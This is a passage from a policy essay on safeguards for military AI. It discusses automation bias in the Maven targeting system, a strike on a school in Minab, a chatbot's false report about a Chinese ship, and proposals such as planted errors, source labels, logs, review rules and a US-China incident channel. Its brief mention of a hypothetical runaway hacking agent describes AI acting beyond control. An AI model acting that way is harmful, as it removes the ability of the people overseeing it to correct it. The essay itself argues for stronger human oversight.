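The broadest international promise on over-reliance on AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China and Russia have not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects the training.

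A UN expert group in Geneva has also drafted rules on autonomous weapons, and its drafts have included operator training and steps against automation bias. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. It deals with weapons that select and attack targets, which excludes most software that only advises people.

A short training course on AI might backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. Nobody was trained in the experiment, so it can't show what a course would do. Still, an hour of slides could make some personnel overconfident while allowing an army to tell other governments that its personnel are trained.

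Practice with feedback looks more promising, since the people in the Wharton experiments who got money and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers. Some airport X-ray machines provide this practice on the job by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then showing the operator whether they spotted it. An intelligence office could plant false answers in its software in the same way. If the software is wrong once in 500 reports, an analyst who reads ten a day will see a real error about every 50 working days. Planting a false answer in one of every 50 reports would add about one error a week.

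The main objection to planting errors is that one could end up in a real intelligence report. To prevent this, the software would have to reveal each planted error before the analyst could send anything.

### Checking against a different source

The law of war already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. This rule is binding, unlike the Political Declaration, but the word "feasible" gives commanders a lot of discretion when they are in a hurry. The rule applies to attacks, so it might not cover a decision to board a cargo ship.

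A check works best when it uses information that the first person or program didn't have. According to Semafor, an internet search could have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. More AI might also have saved the school, because reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

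With the same aim, the essay in War on the Rocks proposes a second AI system to challenge each target. But if both systems use the same outdated database, the second will probably confirm the first one's targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. The obvious objection is that this takes time. If four people each spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, the reviews would take 2,000 hours of work, or more than four days for twenty reviewers working around the clock. A military that did this would have to hire many more reviewers, start reviewing earlier or strike fewer targets. Central Command has instead cut civilian-harm posts, although it later refilled a handful of them.

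### Labels that people can't skip

A source label shows which claims in a report came from AI and whether anyone has checked them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a standard disclosure for AI-generated products, but CNN's sources said the government had no single standard for checking AI output.

The Pentagon is stricter about computer code. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. An intelligence report could easily list the same three facts at the end. The code guidance shows that the Pentagon considers such records practical, though analysts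 can't test a judgment about a rival's intentions the way programmers can test code.

Labels on AI-assisted reports would probably make readers warier, as the Israeli targeting experiments suggest. But if every report carries the words "produced with AI assistance", readers will soon stop noticing them. A specific label, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has read the intercept", would be much harder to ignore.

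People can ignore even a clear warning. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. If the sources are right, commanders had more reason to doubt the target record for the school than Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry suggests.

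A label therefore needs to come with a rule. The targeting software could block a flagged target from going forward until someone has looked at a recent image or a named commander has signed for the exception. Commanders in a hurry might sign hundreds of exceptions, but investigators could use the signatures to count them.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that the Pentagon also has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. It would be hard to persuade any commander to accept a complete pause, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A narrower rule could stop only strikes on targets whose records were as old as the school's.

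### What changed in Maven

Central Command has changed how it picks targets since Minab. It added open data sources to track where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 72news.ru. AI will now check more data to establish what a building is used for. Keating writes that Palantir's upgrades are meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

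These changes address the right failure, since public information showed the school but never reached the main database. But the military has published no results, and some defence officials and outside experts privately warn that another Minab is still quite likely. Automation bias could also cancel part of the gain. Some staff had wrongly assumed that Maven would flag stale intelligence, and now that it is supposed to, they may be less inclined to check for themselves.

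Central Command could test the new version on the February target list. It would need to know how many outdated sites the software catches and how many real military sites it wrongly flags. If the software flagged half the list, planners would soon learn to click past the warnings.

### Logs and named officers

When American forces mistakenly killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. The essay in War on the Rocks uses this case to argue that targeting software must stay auditable, because militaries improve their procedures by studying such failures.

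Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon keep logs of what the software did, including its reasoning in a form people can read. They also propose making one specific person in the chain of command accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets. That person would then have a good reason to ask where the intelligence came from.

Naming one person could let a government use them as a scapegoat, as one of the Indian officers dismissed over the stray missile says the air force did to him. A log would give the named person some protection, because it could show whether the software had hidden a relevant warning. A model's written reasoning is not enough to show this, so the log should also preserve the data and the screen the person saw.

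Logs help people find the cause of a mistake before other crews repeat it, but they do little to prevent the first one. A government can also show the logs to a rival that doubts its explanation.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon could make most of these measures compulsory by rewriting Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was updated to its current version in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets testing requirements, and some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive binds the department, but it isn't a law, and the defence secretary can change it.

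Suppose engineers write a program that recognises missile launchers in pictures. The directive applies if they build it into a drone that attacks what it recognises, but not if they install it on an analyst's computer, where it lists launchers for an officer to approve. Either version could get a school bus destroyed by mistaking it for a launcher.

The usual justification for this difference is that an officer can reject an item on the list, though the software has already shaped it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems and require lawyers to review them as a "means or method of warfare", as they do weapons.

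It would be hard to decide where the extended rule stops, since even a spreadsheet supports decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on systems that generate targets or recommend lethal force, which is sensible for Maven but might not have covered an analyst who asked a chatbot about a cargo list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating even the Pentagon's existing definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

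The same gap appears in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Neither condition would have prevented the military from using Claude in Maven, where people approve the targets.

The directive may change soon. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 to reflect AI's new capabilities. The Pentagon did not appear to have published one by late November, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Trump asked for an update on autonomous weapons, so the new version might still leave out decision support. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules too, but the panel's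 approval doesn't make them law.

### The case for speed

Pentagon leaders have been more interested in removing delays than in adding checks. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI acceleration strategy that describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and concludes that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that doesn't behave exactly as intended. It tells officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive many internal rules. One of its projects would use AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

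The US military's targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April without announcing it, similarly argues that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI may leave the United States no choice but to adopt completely autonomous systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon responded to the report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

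The argument for speed is strong when the enemy sets the deadline. A ship under missile attack, for example, can't wait for legal review. The argument is much weaker for Minab, where the United States chose the day of the attack, and for the Chinese ship, which could have been followed for another day.

Many of the proposed safeguards would also take almost no time. Software can write a log automatically, and an analyst can add a specific label in less than a minute. Careful review of every target would take much longer. The 30-day goal for new models conflicts more directly with testing, because a month is very little time to learn how a model fails in military use. Congress has already called for a standard way to assess military AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want extra testing until it is ready.

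### What nuclear pledges protect

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second pledge usefully adds China but is narrower, because it leaves out "informing" such decisions. Russia has joined neither. Both pledges are political statements with no legal force, and no government lets its rivals inspect the software.

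Imagine warning software combines radar and satellite data into a message that an attack is 95% certain. An officer reads the message to the president, who orders a launch. The data was wrong, but a human made the decision, so the president has kept the 2024 pledge. Whether this breaks the 2022 pledge depends on what "involved" means. If passing on the result is enough, the pledge protects very little. If somebody had to compare the radar and satellite data before the message went out, that person might have stopped the launch.

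American policy on this has become harder to follow. The first version of the Political Declaration contained the 2022 wording, but US officials dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed. A 2024 framework for American national security agencies also prohibited removing humans from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decisions. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance appears to include the framework, and it is unclear whether the new rules keep the prohibition.

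Horowitz thinks governments could agree to keep humans in control of launches even if they use AI for early warning. But he recognizes that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a sudden attack may want an automatic response and refuse to sign, and the signatures of such governments would matter most. An international commission on military AI has proposed making limits on AI in nuclear command legally binding.

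Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In the Chinese version, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly and vaguely that AI should always remain under human control. Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards but said the two had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

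An oral agreement that doesn't define its terms is easy to comply with. Every American strike in Iran, including the one on the school, would probably have met Bessent's standard.

### An agreement about incidents

Some accidents will happen anyway, so governments also need a way to explain them. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and to signal before certain manoeuvres, and it banned mock attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies then met every year to review the incidents. The agreement was binding, though neither side could force the other to follow it.

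Under Horowitz's version, governments would tell each other about AI-enabled autonomous systems they had deployed and share information about accidents. Suppose a navy announces that it will test uncrewed boats in a strait next week, and one rams a rival's patrol vessel during the test. The rival has some reason to believe that the boat malfunctioned because it heard about the test beforehand. An attacker could announce a fake test as cover, but that takes more planning than making up an excuse afterwards.

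Horowitz says the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly" and expects the one he proposes to work best in peacetime. A rival can't see how autonomous a boat is, so it would have to trust the notice. Governments may also fear that sharing information about accidents will help a rival build better weapons.

Such an agreement could build on talks the United States and China already hold. Their militaries meet twice a year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In November 2025 they reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

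### The US-China channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the White House uses "SI incidents", from Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government uses "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

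On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he still spoke of it as something they had agreed to establish. Nine days later in Shenzhen, the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). By late November, neither government appeared to have said that the channel was working, or specified who would answer it or what would count as an incident. A runaway hacking agent would probably count, but a mistaken belief that an officer got from a chatbot might not.

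A channel also works only if people use it. India reportedly did not use its hotlines to Pakistan after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Testing the measures on the ship report

The false report about the Chinese ship passed through several steps, and different measures could have stopped it at each one.

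| Step | Measure that could have helped | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst accepts the chatbot's answer | Practice with planted errors | Enough doubt to open the original intelligence |
| AI drafts the report | A label on the cargo claim | A statement that only a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| The report circulates | An independent check | A second reader with access to the intercepts |
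| Forces prepare to board | A hold on unverified claims | Someone with the authority to delay the aircraft |
| Officials look for the error | A log | The question, the answer and the sources the chatbot used |
| China reacts, if the boarding goes ahead | The AI-incident channel | An American who knows what happened and a Chinese official who answers |

The second reader had the best chance of stopping the report early, because officials found the error once they looked at the intelligence more closely. A label might have led them to do so before the aircraft took off. Training is a less certain fix, because the analyst may have doubted the chatbot and sent the report anyway.

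The current Directive 3000.09 would not have applied, since no autonomous weapon was involved. The nuclear pledges would not have applied either, because they concern the use of nuclear weapons and the report was about nuclear components. The understanding reached in Shenzhen would have changed nothing, because people were preparing the operation and would have carried it out. Horowitz's agreement covers autonomous systems, so it would probably not have applied to a boarding by armed personnel.

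If the boarding had gone ahead and sailors had died, an American official could have used the channel to tell Beijing in the first hour that the operation was based on a chatbot's mistake, but only if someone had already used the log to trace the report back to the chatbot. Chinese officials would then have wanted proof, and the log would have contained classified intercepts that Washington didn't want them to see. The two governments could agree in advance on what such a record should show and which parts each side may black out.
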